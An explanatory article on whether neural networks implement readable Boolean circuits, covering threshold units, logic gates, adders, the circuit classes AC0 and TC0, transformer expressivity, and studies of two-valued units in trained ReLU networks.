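# Threshold units and logic gates: whether neural networks implement readable Boolean circuits

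## What are logic gates and threshold units, and what would it mean for a network to be a circuit?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and responds to the total. A digital chip consists of many logic gates, each of which turns one or two binary inputs into a binary output by a fixed rule. An engineer can go through a chip's design gate by gate and explain every wire. Nobody can do that for a large trained network, because people choose only its layout and an automatic training procedure sets the weights. The question is whether such a network still contains gate-like parts that a person could find and read.

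SFI Press' *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* describes digital computers as cascades of logical operations under a central clock, and neural networks as matrix multiplication and thresholding in loosely coordinated parallel streams. It traces both to one paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* by McCulloch and Pitts (1943). The 1943 paper treated nerve cells as logical devices, so whether a network is a logic circuit was an easy question for the first artificial neurons, but later changes to the neuron made it hard to answer.

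### Gates and the adder

A bit is either 0 or 1. A Boolean function turns a fixed number of bits into one bit, and its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs. Two bits have four combinations, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions of two bits. There are 256 functions of three bits and 65,536 of four. A logic gate computes a Boolean function of a few bits. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is, and NOT reverses its single input.

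A Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to build a circuit for any truth table. Each row with output 1 gets an AND of all the inputs, with a NOT on every input that is 0 in that row, so that the AND outputs 1 only for that row. ORs then combine the results. This method always works, but it is usually very inefficient because the number of rows doubles with each extra input.

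Addition shows how much better a good circuit can be. Binary columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from right to left. A full adder handles one column by adding its two bits and the carry from the column to the right. The total is between 0 and 3, so it is written with two bits, a sum bit that stays in the column and a carry that moves left. Chemeketa's *Adding Numbers with Logic*, an online course text, builds a full adder from five gates: two XOR, two AND and one OR.

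The two bits are a and b, and the incoming carry is c. The first XOR gate takes a and b, and its output p is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The second XOR gate takes p and c and outputs the sum bit. The first AND gate takes a and b, and its output g is 1 when both are 1, which produces a carry whatever the value of c. The second AND gate takes p and c, and its output t is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1 and c is also 1, which also produces a carry. The OR gate takes g and t and outputs the outgoing carry.

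| a | b | c | p = a XOR b | g = a AND b | t = p AND c | sum = p XOR c | carry = g OR t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight full adders in a row add two 8-bit numbers. The outgoing carry of each one feeds the incoming carry of the next, and the first incoming carry is fixed at 0. Engineers call this a ripple-carry adder because a carry can ripple through the whole chain, as it does when adding 127 and 1, which are 01111111 and 00000001 in binary. The rightmost adder receives 1, 1 and no carry, so it outputs sum 0 and carry 1. Each of the next six receives 1, 0 and a carry, and also outputs sum 0 and carry 1. The last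 receives 0, 0 and a carry, and outputs sum 1. The result is 10000000, which is 128. The longest path through the adder is 17 gates, with three in the first full adder and two in each of the other seven.

The whole adder has 40 gates, while its truth table has 65,536 rows. Anyone who understands one full adder and how the carry passes along understands all 40 gates, which is roughly what "readable" means for a circuit. The table gives the same outputs for the same inputs but doesn't show how addition works.

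### The threshold unit

According to Piccinini's (2004) *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts hoped to explain thought by finding nets of neurons whose causal structure mirrors logical inference. They drastically simplified the neuron, treating it as either firing or not firing at each time step. It fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active, unless any inhibitory input is active. All time steps are equal, and the net's structure never changes.

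The form now in general use replaces the counting and the veto with weights. A threshold unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ has the output

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

A negative weight inhibits a unit by making it harder to fire, unlike absolute inhibition, which prevents it from firing. McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any net with one kind of inhibition, there is a net with the other kind that gives the same results, perhaps after a different delay.

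Particular gates are then particular choices of numbers.

| Function | Weights | Threshold | Weighted sums for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| First but not second | 1, −1 | 1 | 0, −1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

NOT has one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0. An input of 0 gives a sum of 0, which reaches the threshold, and an input of 1 gives −1, which does not. The 1943 paper has diagrams for the three functions in the table but none for NOT. Its neurons have thresholds above zero, so a net with silent inputs stays silent, whereas NOT must fire when its input is silent. If thresholds can be zero or below, networks of threshold units can compute every Boolean function, because AND, OR and NOT suffice for every truth table.

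A single unit cannot. Suppose that some unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed XOR. The four rows of the truth table would require:

- inputs 0, 0, output 0: 0 < θ
- inputs 1, 0, output 1: w₁ ≥ θ
- inputs 0, 1, output 1: w₂ ≥ θ
- inputs 1, 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first line makes θ positive, so 2θ is larger than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. The last line contradicts this, so no such unit exists.

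The same argument with the signs reversed shows that one threshold unit cannot compute XNOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. One unit can compute any of the 16 functions of two bits except XOR and XNOR. Of the other 14, two are constant, four copy or reverse one input and ignore the other, and eight, including AND and OR, give one output for a single input combination and the opposite output for the other three. If the four input combinations are drawn as the corners of a square, a threshold unit divides the square with a straight line. The line can separate one corner or two neighbouring corners from the rest, but it cannot separate two opposite corners from the other two, as XOR and XNOR require.

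Three threshold units in two layers can compute XOR, which a single unit cannot. One computes OR, one computes AND, and the third outputs 1 when the OR is true and the AND is false. A full adder built this way takes seven units, because the carry can reuse the AND inside each of its two XORs. A design that takes full advantage of thresholds needs far fewer units and only two layers.

### What changed after 1943

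McCulloch and Pitts worked out their nets by hand, but modern networks get their weights from gradient descent. This procedure calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. It doesn't work on threshold units because a slight change to a weight almost never flips a unit's output from 0 to 1. The calculated effect on the error is therefore nearly always zero, which gives no direction for moving the weight. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, a blog post on training small networks to do logic, describes a milder version of this problem. The author designed a response curve that could model all 16 two-bit functions exactly, then had to reshape it because its flat stretches could stall training.

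Designers therefore use graded units. A ReLU unit adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the result, z, if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit instead outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is always between 0 and 1. Either can behave like a gate, depending on its weights and bias. A sigmoid unit with weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −15 outputs less than 0.01 for the three input pairs where AND is 0 and more than 0.99 for the fourth. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, the outputs are about 0.18, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.62. Rounding gives AND in both cases, but only the first unit behaves much like a logic gate without rounding.

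Rounding a unit's output to 0 or 1 hides differences that can affect later units. One of the networks in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* computes AND using a unit with two weights of 1/3 and no threshold or curve, so its outputs are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. With a cut-off at 0.5, the answers are right. But if another unit adds up the outputs of three such units, three "false" values of 0.33 come to 1, which is more than a single "true" value of 0.67. Each gate on a chip restores its output to a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to do this.

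The XOR proof also applies to a single ReLU or sigmoid unit, even though its output is graded. The output never decreases as the unit's sum rises, so putting a cut-off on the output amounts to putting a threshold on the sum. According to the same blog post, one unit can compute XOR if its response curve rises and then falls, as x·cos(x) does, but such curves are unusual.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and activations (the values its units take while it runs) to try to work out what procedure the network carries out. They look for the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour and try to describe that part in terms a person can follow. Many of their papers call such a part a "circuit" even when it contains nothing like a gate, so "subnetwork" is the safer word.

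### Three claims in one sentence

"The network implements a Boolean circuit" can mean at least three things, and a very small network is enough to show how they differ. Suppose two ReLU units both receive the bits a and b with weights of 1. The first has no bias and outputs h = a + b. The second has a bias of −1 and outputs k, which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's output is h − 2k.

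| Inputs | h | k | Output h − 2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weakest reading, the table claim, is that the network has the same input-output table as some Boolean circuit. This network does, since its output is exactly XOR. But the claim is nearly empty unless we specify the circuit, because any network that takes bits and has a rounded output has some truth table, and the row-by-row recipe above turns any truth table into a circuit. The claim becomes interesting when the circuit is small and familiar, as when a network's table is that of an 8-bit adder. Even then, many circuits share the table. Some adders work out the carries in advance instead of passing them from one bit to the next, and a list of sums and answers would not show which kind the network contained. McCulloch and Pitts had already noted that a patient's behaviour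 does not determine which net of neurons caused it.

The unit claim, which is much stronger, is that each unit in the network is a gate, meaning its activation takes only two values and a small fixed rule determines that value from the unit's inputs. In the 1943 nets, every unit is two-valued by definition. In the XOR network, k is a gate but h is not, because h takes the values 0, 1 and 2.

Ordinary training does not seem to produce many units that pass. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, 2026) compared a model that yields a valid Boolean circuit at every setting of its parameters with matched ordinary networks. The ordinary networks reached comparable accuracy, but only about 10% of their hidden units (those between input and output) were two-valued across all possible inputs. This is strong evidence against the unit claim for those networks. The test is odd in some ways,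 though, because a unit can pass it while computing a hopelessly tangled function of all the inputs, and h fails it even though h is easy to read as a count of the ones.

Most people would want something in between from a readable circuit, the mapping claim. This is the claim that a network has a gate-level description that stays true throughout the computation. The description consists of a Boolean circuit and a statement of which activations stand for each gate's 0 and 1. In the XOR network, for example, we can read h as an OR gate by counting 0 as 0 and anything from 1 upwards as 1. Then k is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND". A gate's value can also be a pattern across many units, and in large networks it often has to be, because the network stores more features than it has units (superposition).

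"Throughout" includes interventions, which replace an activation inside the running network with another value to see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. For example, if an activation in an adding network is the carry into the column worth 8, changing it from its 0 value to its 1 value should raise the answer by exactly 8, whatever the two numbers are. An activation that only correlates with the carry, and that nothing downstream uses, would fail this test. According to Piccinini, McCulloch and Pitts were after something close to this, a match between logic and causes that matching outputs alone cannot establish.

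Suppose both inputs to the XOR network are 1 and k is held at 0. The circuit predicts an output of 1, since OR is on and AND is off, but the network outputs 2. If any output above one half counts as 1, the circuit description is still correct, as it is for every other way of switching k. If the output has to be exactly 0 or 1, the description fails. The result therefore depends on the rule for converting the network's numbers to 0s and 1s, which has to be fixed before the test.

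Interventions can also distinguish circuits that no ordinary input can. In the full adder, g and t are never both 1, so an XOR gate could replace the final OR without changing any sum. The difference shows only when both are forced to 1, because OR then gives a carry and XOR does not. In a chip, this test settles which gate is there. The result is harder to interpret in a trained network, because that combination never arose during training, and the network's response may be an accident of the weights that played no part in how it learned to add.

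## How much more can one threshold unit do than one gate?

With two inputs, a threshold unit is barely more useful than a gate, but its advantage grows with the number of inputs. A function that depends on 100 bits takes at least 99 two-input gates, because each gate combines only two signals into one. A single threshold unit can take all 100 bits as inputs, although it cannot compute most functions of 100 bits.

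### Counting threshold functions

A threshold function is a Boolean function that one threshold unit can compute. The counts of threshold functions below come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
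| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

With five inputs, only about one Boolean function in 45,000 is a threshold function.

The counts have a geometric explanation. The two weights and the threshold of a two-input unit can serve as three coordinates, so every possible unit is a point in space. Each of the four input combinations defines a plane through the origin that separates the units that output 1 for that combination from those that output 0. Two units compute the same function if they lie on the same side of all four planes, so there are as many threshold functions as there are regions between the planes. These planes divide space into 14 regions, the most that four planes through one point can make.

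For n inputs there are 2ⁿ planes in n + 1 dimensions, and the number of regions is at most

2 × [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Three inputs give 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, which is above the true 104 because some of the planes meet in special positions.

Mathematicians have known this upper bound since the early 1960s, but how close the true number comes to it was an open problem for decades. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, gives a proof that for large n the number is almost exactly 2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n). Picking out one threshold function therefore takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits. The proof is very recent, but the leading term n² doesn't depend on it, since Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi had already established the bit formula up to an error proportional to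 n. The formula is accurate only for large n. At nine inputs it gives 63.5 bits, while the OEIS count gives 57.

For a unit with 100 inputs, the formula gives about 9,500 bits. A two-input gate has 16 possible functions, which is 4 bits, so the unit is far more flexible than a gate. But specifying an arbitrary function of 100 inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits (about 10³⁰), one for each row of its truth table, so the unit can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions.

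This limitation makes a single unit easier to identify. Xie also shows that, averaged over all threshold functions of n inputs, about 2n rows of the truth table are enough to distinguish a function from every other threshold function. With 100 inputs, that is about 200 rows out of 10³⁰, provided the rows are chosen to suit the function.

### Parity, and the classes AC0 and TC0

The parity of n bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For two bits it is XOR, so a single threshold unit cannot compute it, but n + 1 units in two layers can. The first layer has n units, each with a weight of 1 on every input. Unit k has a threshold of k, so it outputs 1 when at least k of the inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and gives the first-layer units alternating weights of +1 and −1, starting with +1 for unit 1.

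The eight bits 10110101, for example, contain five ones. Units 1 to 5 output 1 and units 6 to 8 output 0, so the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and outputs 1. If the input had six ones, the total would be 0 and the output unit would output 0.

Parity also takes few two-input gates if the circuit can be deep. Seven XOR gates in three levels compute the parity of eight bits, and 1,023 gates in ten levels compute it for 1,024 bits. The number of levels grows with the number of inputs, whereas the threshold network always has two layers. To compare the two fairly, complexity theorists let AND and OR gates take any number of inputs and ask how many gates a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs.

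Computing the parity of n bits with one layer of ANDs feeding an OR takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ for 64 bits. If an AND ignored one of the inputs, flipping that input while the AND output 1 would change the parity but leave the OR at 1, so the circuit would be wrong in one of the two cases. Every AND must therefore check all n inputs, so it outputs 1 for only one row of the truth table. Parity is 1 in half of the 2ⁿ rows, and each of those rows needs its own AND.

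Using more layers greatly reduces the number of gates needed. An engineer could split the 64 bits into eight groups of eight, compute the parity of each group with 128 ANDs and an OR, and then compute the parity of the eight results in the same way. This takes nine copies of the 8-bit circuit, or 1,161 gates in four layers, not counting NOTs. But Ajtai in 1983, and independently Furst, Saxe and Sipser in 1984, proved that for any fixed number of layers, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute the parity of n bits grows faster than any power of n. Håstad showed in 1987 that with d layers the number grows exponentially, with an exponent of roughly the (d − 1)th root of n.

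Two standard classes of functions, AC0 and TC0, express this difference. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define both using families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n. All circuits in a family have the same depth, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n, and each AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs. AC0 contains the functions that such families can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

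A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights. Conversely, a threshold unit with small whole-number weights is a majority gate with some inputs connected more than once. For example, the unit that fires when 2a + b + c ≥ 3 is a majority gate with inputs a, a, b and c. TC0 is therefore the class of functions that shallow networks of threshold units can compute with a reasonable number of units. Parity and majority are both in TC0 but not in AC0.

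Very little is known about what TC0 leaves out. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though few researchers expect it to.

### An adder in two layers

Sixteen threshold units in two layers can replace the 8-bit ripple-carry adder's long chain of 40 gates. Column i, counting from 0 on the right, is worth 2ⁱ and contains the bits aᵢ and bᵢ.

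The first layer works out all the carries at once. A carry leaves column i when the parts of the two numbers from column 0 up to column i add up to at least 2ⁱ⁺¹, so one unit can compute it directly from the input bits:

cᵢ = 1 if 1(a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) + … + 2ⁱ(aᵢ + bᵢ) ≥ 2ⁱ⁺¹, and 0 otherwise.

The second layer works out the sum bits. Column i contains aᵢ, bᵢ and the incoming carry cᵢ₋₁. Their total equals the sum bit plus twice the outgoing carry, so subtracting twice the outgoing carry leaves the sum bit:

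sᵢ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ − 2cᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The second layer needs the original input bits as well as the carries, so the inputs feed both layers. The last carry, c₇, is the ninth bit of the answer.

As an example, take 200 + 77, or 11001000 + 01001101 in binary.

| Column worth | a | b | First-layer sum | Threshold | Carry out | Second-layer sum | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
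| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 32 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 64 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 149 | 128 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 277 | 256 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

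The sum bits are 00010101, which is 21, and the last carry adds 256, for a total of 277.

Counting only units makes this design look somewhat smaller than it is, because its units have many more inputs than gates do. The eight carry units have 72 incoming connections in total and the sum units have 31, which makes 103, compared with 80 for the 40 gates of the ripple-carry adder. For 64-bit numbers, the threshold design has 4,415 connections and the ripple-carry adder has 640.

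A shallow adder doesn't need threshold units either. Chiang (2024) notes in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that adding two numbers takes no majority gates, so addition is in AC0. A carry leaves column i if some column j, at or below i, has two ones and every column above j, up to and including i, has at least one. An OR of ANDs can express this condition. An 8-bit adder built this way has roughly 90 gates in five layers, not counting NOTs, and the number of ANDs grows with the square of the number of bits. Adding many numbers is outside AC0, because the last bit of the sum of n single bits is their parity, which AC0 circuits can't compute.

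The threshold adder's other drawback is the size of its weights, which double with every column. The last carry unit has weights from 1 to 128 in the 8-bit adder, but up to 2⁶³ in a 64-bit one. A single carry unit cannot avoid this growth. We can see why by comparing two additions that have the same digits above any column k, with exactly one 1 in each of those columns. The first has two ones in column k and none in the columns below, which produces a carry. The second has no ones in column k and two in every column below, which falls just short of a carry. The columns above k contribute the same amount in both cases, so the two weights for column k must add up to more than all the weights for the lower columns combined. This must hold for every k.

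Large weights require precise arithmetic. The last carry unit for 8-bit numbers must distinguish a total of 255 from 256, and the one for 32-bit numbers must distinguish 4,294,967,295 from 4,294,967,296. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can't separate the last two totals, because they represent every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, about 17 million.

More layers can take the place of large weights. Bohossian's doctoral thesis, *Neural logic* (1998), describes earlier results showing that some threshold functions need weights that grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that two layers of units with much smaller weights can replace any such unit. *threshold-computers*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, consists of complete computers with ripple-carry adders, built by hand from threshold units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. An earlier version compared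 numbers in one step using units with weights up to 2³¹, which the developer replaced with several layers of simpler units.

The smallest machine in the collection has 194 threshold units and a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different point in the program if the result is zero or negative. According to the project's documentation, tests covered the subtraction and the jump decision for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The most capable is a processor that can run C programs. These machines show that a network of threshold units can be a readable circuit, at least when a person designs it.

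### One threshold unit in gates

A circuit of gates can also replace a threshold unit. Bohossian credits Muroga with proving by 1971 that every threshold function can be written with whole-number weights, so the circuit only has to add the weights of the active inputs and compare the total with the threshold.

Suppose a unit has 100 inputs and weights between 0 and 255, so each weight fits in 8 bits. Multiplying a weight by an input bit takes no gates, because the circuit connects the input to each position where the weight has a 1. A negative weight would take one NOT gate. For example, −5x is equal to 5(1 − x) − 5, so the circuit can invert the input, give it a weight of 5 and raise the threshold by 5.

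Adding 100 numbers takes 99 adders. If the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs and so on, the first 50 adders handle 8-bit numbers, the next 25 handle 9-bit numbers, and the last one handles 14-bit numbers. Together, the 99 adders contain 887 full adders. The total can be as high as 25,500, which has 15 bits, so comparing it with the threshold takes about 15 more full adders. At five gates per full adder, the circuit has about 4,500 gates. In general, a unit whose weights have k bits takes roughly 5(k + 1) gates per input. A careful designer could use fewer, but a unit with thousands of inputs would still need tens of thousands of gates or more.

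The gate version can also be harder to understand than the unit. "At least 60 of these 100 inputs are on" completely describes a threshold unit with equal weights. The equivalent circuit has several hundred gates, most of which only count inputs. Someone who accepts only two-input gates as parts would have to work out from those gates that the circuit is counting.

### What graded units add

*On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits* (Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, 1991) compared graded units with threshold units on the XOR of two majorities. This function takes two lists of n bits and is 1 when exactly one of them has a majority of ones.

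They proved that five sigmoid units in two layers can compute this function for any n. The idea is easiest to follow with ReLU units, because the arithmetic is exact. Let n be odd, let u be the number of ones in the first list minus n/2, and let v be the same for the second list. Each is positive if its list has a majority of ones and negative otherwise. |u − v| is larger than |u + v| if u and v have opposite signs, and smaller if they have the same sign. Two ReLU units together give |u − v|, because one outputs u − v when that is positive and the other outputs v − u when that is positive. Two more give |u + v| in the same way. The fifth unit checks whether |u − v| − |u + v| is above 0.

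Suppose each list has five bits, with four ones in the first list and one in the second. Then u is 1.5 and v is −1.5, so the difference is 3 − 0 = 3 and the answer is 1. If the second list has three ones instead, v is 0.5, so the difference is 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer is 0.

Maass and colleagues proved that no fixed number of threshold units in two layers can do this for every n, however large the weights. With three layers, five units are again enough, two to compute the majorities and three to compute their XOR. So in this example graded units need one layer fewer than threshold units.

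They save it by using hidden units whose values aren't limited to 0 and 1. A hidden unit that outputs u − v represents how far one count is ahead of the other, and the network needs the size of that lead as well as its sign, so rounding the hidden units to 0 or 1 would break the computation. A network trained on this task might therefore work perfectly without any hidden unit that stands for "the first list has a majority".

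The same paper also shows, however, that sigmoid and threshold circuits of the same depth compute the same Boolean functions if the weights and the number of units grow no faster than a power of n. This result also requires the output to keep a minimum distance from its cut-off, which rules out circuits that depend on unlimited precision. Using sigmoid units can therefore reduce the number of units or layers, but the circuits remain in TC0.

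### Transformers as threshold circuits

Large language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network of ReLU units then processes each position separately. The number of layers stays fixed however long the text is, so a transformer looks a lot like a constant-depth circuit.

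Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They assumed that a transformer reading n tokens does its arithmetic with a number of bits proportional to log n, which is about 20 for a million tokens. They then showed that replacing each layer with threshold circuits turns a transformer with d layers into a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where s is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. Since s doesn't depend on n, the transformer is in TC0. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), showed that any such transformer is equivalent to a formula in first-order logic with an added quantifier meaning "for most positions".

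What a transformer can compute depends on its numerical precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list results showing that if the number of bits stays fixed as the text gets longer, transformers with the usual kind of attention can only do what AC0 circuits do, so they can't compute parity for every length. Extra precision beyond log n bits makes less difference. Chiang proved that transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits grows as a power of n, though he acknowledges that this is far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

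These results suggest that transformers can't do some tasks in a single pass. One of Chiang's examples is working out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. A transformer can check that the brackets in such formulas match, but it can't evaluate formulas of every length unless TC0 equals the seemingly larger class NC1, which most theorists doubt.

The limits apply to models that must handle inputs of every length, so they don't prevent a particular model from computing parity or evaluating formulas up to some length. They also apply only to a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in can do more. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that one idealised type of transformer, given a number of steps that grows as a power of n, can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

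### Why an equivalent circuit may be unreadable

Proofs show that a language model has an equivalent threshold circuit and explain how to build it, but building it would not reveal the circuits inside the model. The construction makes a small circuit for each arithmetic operation in the network and joins these circuits together. A person reading the result would find adders and multipliers for every weight, and would learn only that the network multiplies and adds, which is already known. The circuit would also be much larger than the network.

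The same construction works for an untrained transformer with random weights, and the resulting circuit would have the same depth and roughly the same size as a trained model's. The existence of an equivalent circuit therefore can't explain why the trained model is good at its task.

Even a circuit that a person designed can become hard to read. The files in *threshold-computers* name the parts and record what connects to what, so anyone can look up, say, the carry gate in the last full adder of the 8-bit adder. One version of the processor has no such graph of gates, because the developer compiled it into a stack of matrices containing only −1, 0 and 1, with a threshold step after each matrix multiplication. The matrices still implement a processor that its designer understands gate by gate, but someone who received only the matrices would face much the same problem as someone trying to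 read a trained network.

The threshold adder and the ripple-carry adder give the same answer to every sum and agree on every carry along the way. A researcher who recorded the threshold adder's units would find one for each carry and could reasonably mistake it for a ripple-carry adder. Suppose the researcher repeats 200 + 77 and forces the carry from the column worth 4 into the column worth 8 to be 1 instead of 0. In the ripple-carry adder this adds 8, and the answer becomes 285. In the threshold adder the change still adds 8, but the sum bit in the column worth 4 also depends on that carry and falls from 1 to 0, so the answer is 281. The change doesn't affect the threshold adder's later carries, because each is computed directly from the input bits.

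## Can a trained network be rewritten, unit by unit, as logic gates?

Every unit in the threshold adder outputs 0 or 1, so each one has a truth table and can be replaced by a circuit of gates. Most trained networks use ReLU units, whose outputs can take many values even when all the inputs are bits. A researcher can translate such a network unit by unit only if its units happen to take just two values or are modified to do so.

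### How many trained units are two-valued?

Li and colleagues count a unit as Boolean if it takes at most two values over all possible binary inputs. The values don't have to be 0 and 1, so a unit that outputs only 0 or 3.7 is Boolean. In the small XOR network, k = ReLU(a + b − 1) is Boolean, but h = ReLU(a + b) is not, because it takes three values.

They applied the test to networks trained to reproduce the truth tables of Boolean functions defined by formulas. Training used every row of each table, and a network succeeded only if it got every row right. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often networks fitted a complete table, not how well they handled unseen inputs. They trained ReLU networks of three sizes, with five random seeds for each.

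| Average number of parameters | Tables reproduced exactly | Two-valued units, first hidden layer | Two-valued units, average over hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| 683 | 99.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| 1,154 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% |

In these shares, a unit counts as two-valued if each of its activations is within 0.001 of one of the two values. A stricter check gave almost the same results. The 10% in the paper's summary is for the first hidden layer. Larger networks fitted more tables, but their units were no more likely to be two-valued.

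We should expect a low share from ReLU units, whatever they have learned. A unit with no bias outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. When only one input is 1, it outputs that input's weight if the weight is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two different positive weights therefore give the unit at least three output values. Li and colleagues prove that if the weights are random, and half of them are positive on average, such a unit with n inputs fails the test with probability at least 1 − (n + 2)/2ⁿ, which is 96% for eight inputs. Training rewards a network for correct answers, whether or not its hidden units are two-valued.

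The test can also count too many units. A unit whose weighted sum is never positive passes because it outputs 0 for every input, even though it contributes nothing. But a unit that fails can still serve as one or more gates. For example, a threshold unit that receives only the output of the three-valued unit h computes OR if its threshold is 1 and AND if its threshold is 2, so the next layer can obtain both functions from h alone.

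Li and colleagues also rounded the activations, counting a unit's activation as 1 if it was at or above that unit's activation for the all-zero input. After rounding, 46% to 48% of first-layer units exactly matched a single input, its negation or a two-input gate. Across all hidden layers, 55% to 57% of units matched a gate applied to two rounded units from the layer before. But most of the matches across layers were with the constant function TRUE, and they warn against reading these matches as evidence of real logic.

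The choice of cut-off probably explains many of these constants. The unit k outputs 0 for the all-zero input, so its cut-off is 0. A ReLU unit never outputs less than 0, so every activation of k reaches the cut-off, and rounding turns k, a perfect AND gate, into constant TRUE. A cut-off slightly above 0 would have recovered the AND. Rounding also turns every other ReLU unit that outputs 0 for the all-zero input into constant TRUE, including every first-layer unit with a bias of 0 or less. The rounding results are therefore weak evidence of how many units behave like gates.

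### A model that samples gates

Li and colleagues' own model avoids the problem because all its units are gates. Each unit has adjustable scores for the signals it could read from the previous layer and for the 16 two-input gates it could apply. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If one gate has a score of 7.3 and the other fifteen have 0, its probability is 99%. Sampling two inputs and one gate for every unit from these probabilities produces a Boolean circuit, whatever the scores are.

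The scores can change gradually, so gradient descent can train them. During training, each unit outputs a blend of all 16 gates, weighted by their probabilities. Afterwards, the researchers keep only the most probable inputs and gate for each unit, which leaves a single circuit. Differentiable logic gate networks use a similar method.

The model reproduced 97.1% of the truth tables exactly, slightly fewer than the ReLU networks did. The paper is unclear about whether this figure is for the blend or for the final circuit. According to one passage, the team computed accuracy from the model's predictions with a cut-off at 0.5, but according to another, they used the most probable choices. This matters because replacing a blend with a single gate can change the output. The best version of the model also started with hints, calculated from each truth table, about which pairs of inputs were most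 informative.

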